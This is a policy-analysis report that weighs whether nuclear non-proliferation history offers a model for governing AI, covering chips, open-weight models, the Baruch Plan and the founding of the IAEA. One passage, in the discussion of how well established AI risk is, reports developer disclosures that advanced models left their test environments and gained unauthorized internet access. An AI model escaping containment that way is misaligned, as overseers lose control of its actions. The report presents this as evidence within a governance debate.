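# How Nuclear Governance Overcame Obstacles Now Said to Be Unique to AI

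## The objections about AI and the argument from nuclear history

Since 1945 governments have used treaties, an international agency and inspections to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and limit their testing, while still allowing nuclear power. As artificial intelligence (AI) has grown more capable, politicians, company heads and scholars have asked whether states could control it in similar ways. Many of them doubt it because knowledge of how to build AI travels easily, private firms build it for profit, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Others reply that efforts to control nuclear technology faced versions of all three obstacles and that rival states reached agreements anyway.

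The comparison between AI and nuclear technology moved into politics in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating a technology, according to the historian Röhrlich in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The IAEA checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an equivalent agency for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Gibbons (2026) judges in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that by September 2026 the nuclear comparison had apparently prevailed over at least fifty others, including electricity and the Industrial Revolution.

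### The claimed differences

Most critics begin with physical material. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London policy institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) observe that nobody can make a bomb without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave measurable traces that help inspectors find secret work. Because AI is software, they think it is "difficult, if not impossible, to contain", especially as developers publish models for anyone to download. They conclude that inspections like the IAEA's would not work for AI.

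AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the same point in terms of excludability, meaning how far an owner can keep others from a resource. AI's closest equivalent to uranium is compute, the computing power used to train and run models. A handful of companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate the supply of the chips that provide it. The essay argues that this bottleneck is unlikely to last, because smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms have every incentive to catch up, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. The essay describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members hold something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

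A second difference is who builds the technology. States designed and built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies with strong commercial motives build most AI, faster than governments can regulate it. *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published in September 2026 and that the Azerbaijani outlet Minval carries in Russian translation, emphasizes this difference. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, traces the same objection to Klyman and Piliero, Sepasspour, and Stewart.

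Another objection is that the danger from AI is less well established than the danger from nuclear weapons. Afina and Lewis hold that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable risk from early on, as Hiroshima and Nagasaki proved, and that no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI existed when they wrote in June 2023. Three years later, the *Foreign Affairs* essay cites disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The essay still finds no equivalent of Hiroshima. It argues that these incidents are unlikely to sustain the political pressure that lasting oversight needs, because they are far from most people's experience and have done no large-scale damage.

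Critics add several differences that have no obvious nuclear counterpart:

- AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. Afina and Lewis, AI Frontiers and the *Foreign Affairs* essay all press this, as do Kaushik and others whom Hatz cites.
- Even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises by degrees with its performance. This is the third of the AI Frontiers objections.
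- AI develops fast and along an uncertain path, a point that Hatz credits to Sepasspour.
- Nothing in the world of nuclear weapons resembles releasing a powerful, improvable capability to the public, in a passage of the *Foreign Affairs* essay that Gibbons quotes.

These writers make claims of different strength. Afina and Lewis come close to calling containment impossible. AI Frontiers denies that AI governance is doomed and objects only to modeling it on nuclear governance, while the *Foreign Affairs* article calls it harder than the nuclear case. All of them want some governance. Afina and Lewis would borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration's staged approval of products and from the international panel that assesses climate science. AI Frontiers would borrow from the bodies that set standards for civil aviation and telecommunications. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of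 the AI Nuclear Analogy*, say that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before international frameworks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which instruments to use, and evidence that nuclear agreements were possible does not address that question.

### The case for learning from the nuclear record

People on the other side have proposed fairly specific designs. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an arrangement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could hold powerful chips. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, combines three commitments: states regulate the most capable models at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and together withhold essential inputs from states that don't join.

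Calls for a treaty grew more concrete in 2026. A column that the Rim Country Gazette reposted in October reports that Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, wants an international AI treaty with inspections among countries, modeled on the nuclear arms deals between Washington and Moscow. The columnist worries that those deals are breaking down. Any AI treaty would also have few existing controls to build on. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, both limited only by money and physics.

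Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, argues that nuclear history offers lessons for AI but not a blueprint. She disputes the story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed that they could not stop it, and the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to them as the future of AI looks to policymakers now. She also rejects the idea that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most crises over proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, were about where that line lay, and states had to negotiate it. They adopted whatever they could agree on, which was seldom the most foolproof design available.

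This weakens the critics' contrast on the certainty of the danger and the clarity of the line, but it does not affect the contrast between uranium and software.

### What the nuclear agreements control

Reactors and bombs both run on fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three new neutrons. If on average at least one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. A reactor keeps that average at one so that its output stays level, while a bomb pushes it well above one, and fissions multiply until the device blows itself apart. Materials that can sustain a chain reaction are called fissile, and the most important are uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

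Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. The same kind of plant can do both, and a state that makes its own reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for bomb material. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and loses none of those 7, it must remove about 825 of the other 993 atoms to reach 4 percent, but only about 167 more to reach 90 percent.

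Plutonium is another route to a weapon. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 in a few steps. A chemical plant can then separate the plutonium from the used fuel. An ordinary power program therefore produces a weapons material as a by-product, which is why inspectors visit power stations.

One agency and two treaties recur in the argument about AI. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and applies safeguards by keeping accounts of nuclear material and by monitoring and inspecting facilities. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The NPT requires members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards.

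| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July–August 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb, then destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy; it fails |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
| October 1952 | Britain tests its first bomb |
| December 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech |
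| 1957 | The IAEA comes into being |
| 1958 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union open talks on a test ban and soon divide over inspections |
| February 1960 | France tests its first bomb |
| October 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis |
| August 1963 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| October 1964 | China tests its first bomb |
| July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature |
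| March 1970 | The NPT enters into force |

In 1963 President Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, but nine have them today. The *Foreign Affairs* essay gives both figures, and people who see the nuclear order as a success often base their case on the difference.

### The nuclear rebuttal

This report calls the argument from nuclear history to AI the nuclear rebuttal. It can be applied to any one obstacle, such as private firms building the technology for profit.

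1. If X made international governance impossible, no technology that faced X would ever have come under it.
2. Nuclear technology faced X.
3. Nuclear technology came under international governance.
4. Therefore X does not make international governance impossible.

The argument is valid, and it requires only that AI and nuclear weapons share X. Pointing out other differences does not refute the argument unless one of them makes X a different obstacle for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

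The critic can give a better reply, that X was only ever part of the objection. AI Frontiers claims both that technical knowledge spreads without limit and that using it requires no scarce material. Knowledge of nuclear physics spread too, but uranium and plutonium stayed hard to get, so nuclear history is not a counterexample to the combined objection. Much therefore depends on whether controlling chips can limit AI the way controlling fissile material limited nuclear weapons.

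Even where the rebuttal works, it shows only that governing AI is possible, because one success is almost no evidence of how often others will follow. The nuclear record also includes failures, such as the Baruch Plan, and its successes depended on particular conditions. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarizes, hold that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no similar basis for a multilateral agreement on AI until the major powers share some understanding of what stability in AI would mean. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, is more pessimistic. Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can settle into a stable pattern, as the Cold War powers did with deterrence, but he likens the AI race to a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed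 toward each other and a single misjudgment ends the game.

Luck also played a part in the success of nuclear governance. In October 1962, according to the *Foreign Affairs* article, Washington and Moscow were one or two decisions away from nuclear war. If that war had happened, nobody would now cite the nuclear order as a precedent.

### What scholars use the comparison for

Research on AI governance also uses nuclear history for purposes other than this rebuttal. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI governance from the nuclear domain, and reviewed 43 studies. She sorted them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

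Hatz's central finding is that scholars use the comparison in ways that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely similar. Some borrow concepts from nuclear history. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side attacks because both would perish, into a proposal in which rival states deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Others draw warnings from it, as Ord did when he concluded from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project that secrecy would protect an AI project's lead only briefly, since key ideas would leak to rivals. The comparison also widens the range of proposals that people will take seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe showed that between 1944 and 1951 statesmen seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, an idea that would have seemed naive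 in ordinary times. Hatz also considers it useful to discover that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The finding may not generalize far, because she included only studies that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. Her sample therefore leans toward scholars who already expected the comparison to be worth making. The review shows how they use the comparison, but checking whether their lessons are right requires looking at the history itself.

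### Five tests for each obstacle

The rebuttal can go wrong in its second premise, its third premise, or its inference from the nuclear case to a forecast about AI. Readers can catch the usual mistakes by asking five questions about each obstacle.

1. **Did nuclear technology face the obstacle?** The two versions have to match. A physicist who learned how a bomb works still had no bomb, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can run it on suitable hardware. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt models. Leaked physics is a fair parallel for leaked know-how and a poor one for leaked weights.

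2. **Did it face the obstacle when states made the agreement?** In the mid-1950s, critics of the comparison point out, risky nuclear technology was largely in the hands of states. If a commercial industry grew up only after an agreement, the case may show that the agreement survived the industry. It cannot show that states reached it over the industry's resistance.

3. **Did the agreement deal with the obstacle or leave it out?** The test ban of 1963 left out underground tests, the ones over which the parties had quarreled about inspection. That is a real way to reach an agreement, but what it teaches is how to narrow one, and a narrow AI treaty might omit the very thing its supporters fear most.

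4. **Did the agreement change what states did?** Afina and Lewis call IAEA safeguards extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. The *Foreign Affairs* authors give much of the credit elsewhere, to American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, for instance, and to the cost that put off Sweden and Switzerland. If they are right, a signed treaty is weak evidence of a governed technology.

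5. **Do the means that states used exist for AI?** Inspectors weigh uranium and take samples for traces of it. Seismometers and satellites watch from outside a country's borders. An AI agreement would need something comparable to count or detect, and chips are the leading candidate. If no such means exists, the nuclear case still defeats the claim that the obstacle rules out governance in principle, but it gives a negotiator nothing to work with.

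## How nuclear knowledge spread and control moved to materials

The US government tried to keep the knowledge behind the atomic bomb to itself, but the Soviet Union ended its monopoly within about four years, and from the mid-1950s the US gave much of the knowledge away. Bombs still did not become common, partly because making one takes fissile material as well as knowledge. People who argue that the spread of know-how does not rule out governing AI are relying on this history.

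### Secrecy, 1945 to 1949

Physicists in many countries knew the principles of the bomb before the American project got under way in 1940. They knew that a chain reaction in uranium might grow with explosive force. They also understood the principles of every method the project later used to separate uranium-235, as the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth recalled in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962). They did not know whether this knowledge would yield a practical weapon. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that it would, which Smyth called "the great disclosure". After that, any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could eventually make a bomb.

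Six days after Hiroshima, the US government released the *Smyth Report* (1945), Smyth's official account of the atomic bomb project. Smyth wrote in his preface that the report was for engineers and scientists who could explain the bomb to their fellow citizens, because he thought only informed citizens could judge policy wisely. The people responsible for secrecy also wanted an official account, but to limit disclosure. They expected so large a project to leak, and the report would mark the limit of what anyone could reveal. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, stated that limit in his foreword and threatened severe penalties for anyone who disclosed or obtained more.

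Groves released the broad picture, including which ways of making fissile material had worked, but withheld the engineering details. He assumed people could piece the broad picture together from the newspapers. Some critics objected that it was the valuable part, because anyone who pursued the right approach would work out the details.

Some details also became public. By-products of fission can absorb neutrons and shut down a reactor, and this had almost stopped the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. The Army's first printing of the report contained a sentence about the near failure. The Princeton University Press edition left it out a month later, but the Russian translation includes it word for word. An American physicist who compared the texts in 1948 concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had screened the report in great detail.

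Congress tried to restore control with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act). The Act put atomic energy under a civilian commission and created a legal category, restricted data, for information about weapons and the production of fissile material. Such information was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone. After the Act ended the wartime exchange of nuclear information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, Britain went on to build its own.

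By then the Soviet Union had a bomb design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had described the plutonium weapon to Soviet intelligence in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. The test still surprised the US government. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear weapons at the funder Longview Philanthropy, notes in Asterisk that a US intelligence report from earlier that year gave 1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely.

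Smyth later judged that his report and the spies had probably mattered little compared with knowing the basic principles and knowing that a bomb would work. He thought more secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months, or perhaps a year or two. He had an interest in this verdict, since he was judging his own report. He pointed out that the Soviet Union soon had a hydrogen bomb even though the United States never officially released information on it, but this is weak evidence because it doesn't show how much spies contributed. Smyth is more convincing when he says that other countries had to make an enormous engineering and industrial effort whatever they had read. The Soviet Union had a design in 1945 and still needed four years, largely because it had to find uranium and make plutonium.

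### Deliberate release

After Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, the United States began to share civilian nuclear technology to win influence abroad. In August 1955, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic program, presided over a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Delegates from both sides of the Cold War presented about a thousand papers, which covered reactor design and even the chemistry of separating plutonium from used fuel. That same year, Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened a school that trained foreign engineers and scientists to work with reactors. India sent people abroad for such training, and it exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

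Many observers expected nuclear weapons to spread widely as a result. Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Moeed Yusuf's survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, cited in Asterisk, found that an overwhelming majority treated further spread as inevitable. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told Kennedy in a secret study that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973. He expected many others to follow, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

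Atoms for Peace has a mixed reputation among people who study proliferation. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) writes that the program probably sped up the spread of weapons. He also quotes the historian Peter Lavoy's judgment that it produced many of the most important parts of today's controls. The program could have done both. A state that accepted a foreign reactor gained trained staff and a possible source of plutonium, but it also gave its supplier a chance to set conditions that a state working alone would not have had to accept.

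### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s American analysts had gone from asking which country would be the fourth to get the bomb to worrying that an indefinite number would. They called this the Nth country problem. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how far such a country could get without access to classified information. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that obtains declassified records, has published the surviving documents.

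Livermore gave the task to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson from Berkeley and David Pipkorn from the University of Illinois. Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team had to produce a credible design for a weapon of "militarily significant" power, a small number of which would give a small nation some influence in foreign affairs.

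They could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified computing and technical help, but had to avoid all contact with classified information. They still held security clearances, because under American law anything useful they invented would immediately be classified. The committee that supervised them communicated with them only in writing. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the final report, said this was because the laboratory wanted to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

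Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took the physicists three years of part-time work, or about three person-years of labor. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966. In April 1967 they submitted the design for a hypothetical test, in which the laboratory assessed on paper how it would perform.

The officials involved called the experiment a success. When Frank introduced the briefings that Dobson and Selden later gave around the US government, he treated only two facts as unclassified: that the two physicists had used open sources, and that they had succeeded. A State Department announcement at the time described the design as workable. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling them that their bomb would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

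In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian of nuclear secrecy Wellerstein (2012) is not persuaded that the bomb would have worked well. The government has blacked out the passages that would settle the matter, and the readable fragments suggest that it would not have. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reported that some of the young physicists' figures disagreed with the laboratory's own calculations, which used computer codes the physicists did not have. The reviewers also thought the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. The best remaining evidence that the bomb would have worked well is Dobson's memory of one remark, and "order of magnitude" covers a wide range. In 2025 Wellerstein told Gizmodo, in *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, that the whole point of the experiment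 was that heavy secrecy would not stop a country with three physicists from designing a weapon. This need not contradict his doubts, since a government with more people and time could improve on an imperfect design.

Two qualifications matter more for the comparison with AI. First, Frank put the three in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates and did not think that just any three would have succeeded. Second, they designed a bomb but did not make one. According to an appendix to their report, plutonium would be the main expense of making it. A typical estimate for the reactor and processing plants was $60 million, well over half a billion dollars at today's prices, and running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year.

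### Why designs did not become bombs

The wartime project also spent most of its money on the factories that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and only a small share on the laboratory that designed the bombs. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people, and its plants and workforce were comparable in size to the American car industry, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

As early as 1946, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed that an international authority own or run the mines and plants that supply material for bombs. The superpowers did not adopt the idea, but later controls also focused on materials and equipment. Reactors are hard to hide and plutonium can be weighed and recorded, whereas an inspector cannot check what an engineer remembers from Geneva. Suppliers began to attach conditions to sales of reactors and fuel, and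 the IAEA began to inspect. In 1974 exporting countries agreed on a "trigger list" of nuclear goods that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and states wrote such rules into their domestic law.

Governments still tried to keep nuclear knowledge secret. In 1979 the US Department of Energy sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources. The government won a temporary injunction but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The government still censors the Nth Country papers. Vermeer finds that in other technologies, too, controls on information are often necessary but not sufficient, and that effective governance tends to concentrate on physical things.

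Robichaud's article in Asterisk identifies highly enriched uranium and plutonium as the limiting factor for nuclear weapons, but its explanation for the small number of nuclear states is mainly political. Most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it, and about two dozen countries today could build one fairly quickly but have not. Scarcity explains very little about those countries' restraint, though it does explain why a state could not build a bomb on impulse. Because the material was scarce, a weapons program took years and large buildings, which gave other governments the time they needed to notice it and to offer protection or threaten sanctions.

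### The centrifuge and the Khan network

The material barrier also weakened. During the war and for decades afterward, the United States enriched most of its uranium by gaseous diffusion. A diffusion plant pumps uranium as a gas through many hundreds of porous barriers in sequence, and the lighter molecules pass through each one slightly more easily. The pumps need enormous amounts of power. A gas centrifuge instead spins the gas at very high speed, so the heavier molecules drift toward the wall and the lighter ones collect near the center.

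Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Gaseous diffusion used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit, and modern centrifuges use roughly 50. A plant that does 10,000 units a year, which is small by commercial standards, would draw about 2.7 megawatts continuously with diffusion and about 57 kilowatts with centrifuges, roughly what a few dozen American homes use. A centrifuge plant also fits into an ordinary industrial building and can grow one machine at a time. Enrichment is therefore much easier for a government to hide than it was in 1950.

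Governments anticipated the problem, and in 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, some of which had been public. But this secrecy also failed. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan bought much of what it needed from European suppliers, built an enrichment plant and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan was running an international sales network that supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network collapsed after authorities seized a shipment of parts bound for Libya in 2003, and Khan confessed on television a few months later.

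Robichaud thinks the controls held up surprisingly well against Khan's network. Iran is evidence against this view, since its enrichment program grew from technology the network sold. North Korea also got the bomb, but its first ones used plutonium from its own reactor. Libya's failure supports Robichaud's view, since it had money, centrifuge parts and even drawings of a bomb but never got a working enrichment plant. Frank had told officials in the 1960s that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that transferring understanding was much harder. Much of the skill in such work is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and from experienced colleagues.

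So the controls on material and equipment were breached too, about thirty years after the controls on knowledge. A determined state could get around them at great expense, and few tried.

### Know-how and model weights

The history of nuclear governance counters the claim that AI cannot be governed because AI know-how spreads. Nuclear know-how had already spread through publication, theft and then deliberate policy before states made the main agreements. Dobson and Selden submitted their design in April 1967, and the NPT opened for signature in July 1968. The negotiators controlled nuclear materials, which knowledge alone could not replace, so they did not need the rest of the world to remain ignorant. Compute may be the equivalent for AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that it is the one aspect of AI that governments can control, and they put the combined American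 and Chinese share of the world's supply at more than two-thirds.

The rebuttal does not work for model weights, because whoever copies them gets the finished product, not just instructions for making it. The developer has already supplied the compute, data and skill needed to train the model. Tacit knowledge offers little protection here, since people can run a model without knowing how to train one.

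Developers also give weights away. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through its own servers. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, explains that publication is permanent. Users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them where nobody is watching, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Klyman and Piliero contrast this with the movement of reactors, centrifuges and scientists across borders, which is relatively easy to notice.

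The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed frontier AI, the most capable models of the moment, by an average of four months since January. For each day of that period, its researchers found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model on an index combining many tests. The gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag grows to six months under a stricter rule that requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than the older leader's.

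Both figures may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on tests that developers have not seen, and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest systems. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. Doubling the gap on Epoch's main measure would still put it at less than a year.

The lag also varies by field. On skills for attacking computer systems, AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026), is 6 to 7 months. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and ended when one more country got the bomb, whereas anyone with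 suitable hardware can have an open-weight model once it catches up with an earlier leader.

People who still hope for nuclear-style controls can point out that the most capable weights remain closed, as AISI has consistently found on its cyber tests, and that only a few firms hold them. Copying a model also does not copy the chips that run it. Someone with stolen weights and a modest number of chips can run the model for a few users, but serving millions of people, or running thousands of copies at once on a research project, takes data centers. If governments can keep track of the chips, control over large amounts of compute would limit how much anyone could do with a copied model.

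This reply is good where the danger comes from AI at large scale, but poor where a single copy can do serious harm. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. One run of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost an estimated $46. The model stalled well short of the end, but clearly not for lack of money. The hardware requirement also falls over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

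Governments can still act before a developer publishes a model's weights. The United States has set up a voluntary review of certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Timing matters more for AI than it did for nuclear technology. Nuclear exporters agreed on their trigger list 29 years after the Smyth Report, and the list was still useful because every new bomb program needed new material. A rule about releasing weights has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

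## How the IAEA was founded between rivals

To control nuclear materials across borders, governments needed an agreement that included both the United States and the Soviet Union, which distrusted each other. Their first negotiation, in 1946, aimed to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and failed within about six months. A second, much less ambitious negotiation produced the IAEA in 1957. Hatz found that AI researchers mostly draw warnings from the first negotiation, but Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent.

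### The plan for international ownership

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the US government needed a proposal to bring to it. The committee under Acheson and Lilienthal asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to write one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 the most detailed plan for international control that Americans produced.

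The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. If every country could run its own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to detect small diversions from a large legal industry, and a government could seize the whole stock whenever it chose. They proposed that a UN Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Any national enrichment plant would then violate the agreement, so inspectors would not have to prove what its owner meant to do with the product. States could still run power stations on fuel from the Authority, under its license and inspection.

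The Authority would supply "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a weapon. Such fuel is not technically possible, though people believed at the time that it was. The consultants planned better for the risk that the agreement would collapse, by having the Authority spread its plants over several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, others would have plants too. The plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on quick punishment, so it depended on the two powers working together, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

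President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, and Baruch made it harsher and friendlier to business. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. His Authority would own or manage only the most dangerous activities and leave mining and refining to private industry. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

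Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons instead. States would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violators under its own laws. Two UN committees would exchange scientific information and monitor compliance, but the Security Council would supervise them, and its permanent members would keep their veto.

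### Why the talks collapsed

Baruch concentrated on the veto, but it probably had little strategic value. If the agreement broke down, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and a veto could not stop a country from making that threat. The order of the steps was a more serious problem, because each side asked the other to take the first irreversible one. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed secret information while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could abandon the process partway through at little cost. Under Gromyko's order, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone knew whether the new committees could detect a secret Soviet program.

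By mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda, though the Soviets also hoped to learn about the American program. On 1 July, while the commission was still discussing the plans, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto because the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 in 1959.

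RAND's Boudreaux and colleagues, whose report Hatz summarizes, conclude that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They infer that an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. That is sensible, but fairer terms might not have saved the 1946 talks. Stalin had given his bomb project top priority after Hiroshima, and he would have had to stop it while the United States still had the only working bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. They also warn that historians have written much less about the Soviet side, and that a single episode is weak evidence about what must happen, since one large shock could have changed the outcome.

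### From Atoms for Peace to the Statute

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons had been over for four years when Eisenhower spoke to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He asked governments with fissile material to give some of it to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for use in electricity, medicine and agriculture. He did not ask them to ban the bomb or hand over their plants. Each side would give up only what it chose to contribute, so neither had to trust the other much.

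Eisenhower presented the plan as a way to share civilian technology and slow the spread of weapons. Röhrlich finds that the United States also wanted to make nuclear development look legitimate despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military uses, and take a leading part in the new order. Two days after the speech Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much material as the Russians and still improve its relative position. American manufacturers also wanted to sell reactors abroad, and a 1954 law opened the way for them.

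The Soviet government at first wanted states to renounce nuclear weapons before discussing an agency. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also told the Americans in 1954 that the plan could spread bomb material, since power reactors make plutonium. The United States went ahead anyway and drafted a statute with seven friendly countries, several of them uranium producers. The Soviet Union then faced the prospect of an agency that its rival had designed and would dominate. In 1955 it accepted the draft as a basis for talks, without the ban it had demanded, and began to offer nuclear help to its own allies.

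In early 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the drafting group, expanding it from eight members to twelve. That autumn, 81 states met in New York to settle the text. The sharpest dispute was now between suppliers and recipients. India's Homi Bhabha argued that safeguards would apply to countries that needed help but not to those that already had weapons. He especially opposed a clause letting the agency decide what happened to plutonium from a recipient's reactors. Under the compromise, a state could keep the plutonium it needed for research and for reactors that existed or were under construction, as long as the material stayed under safeguards. The agency could demand that the state deposit the rest.

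The conference approved the Statute unanimously on 23 October 1956, the day Hungarians rose against Soviet rule. The Soviet invasion that followed did not undo the agreement. The Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, after 18 states ratified it, including at least three of the five main nuclear suppliers.

### Help in exchange for inspection

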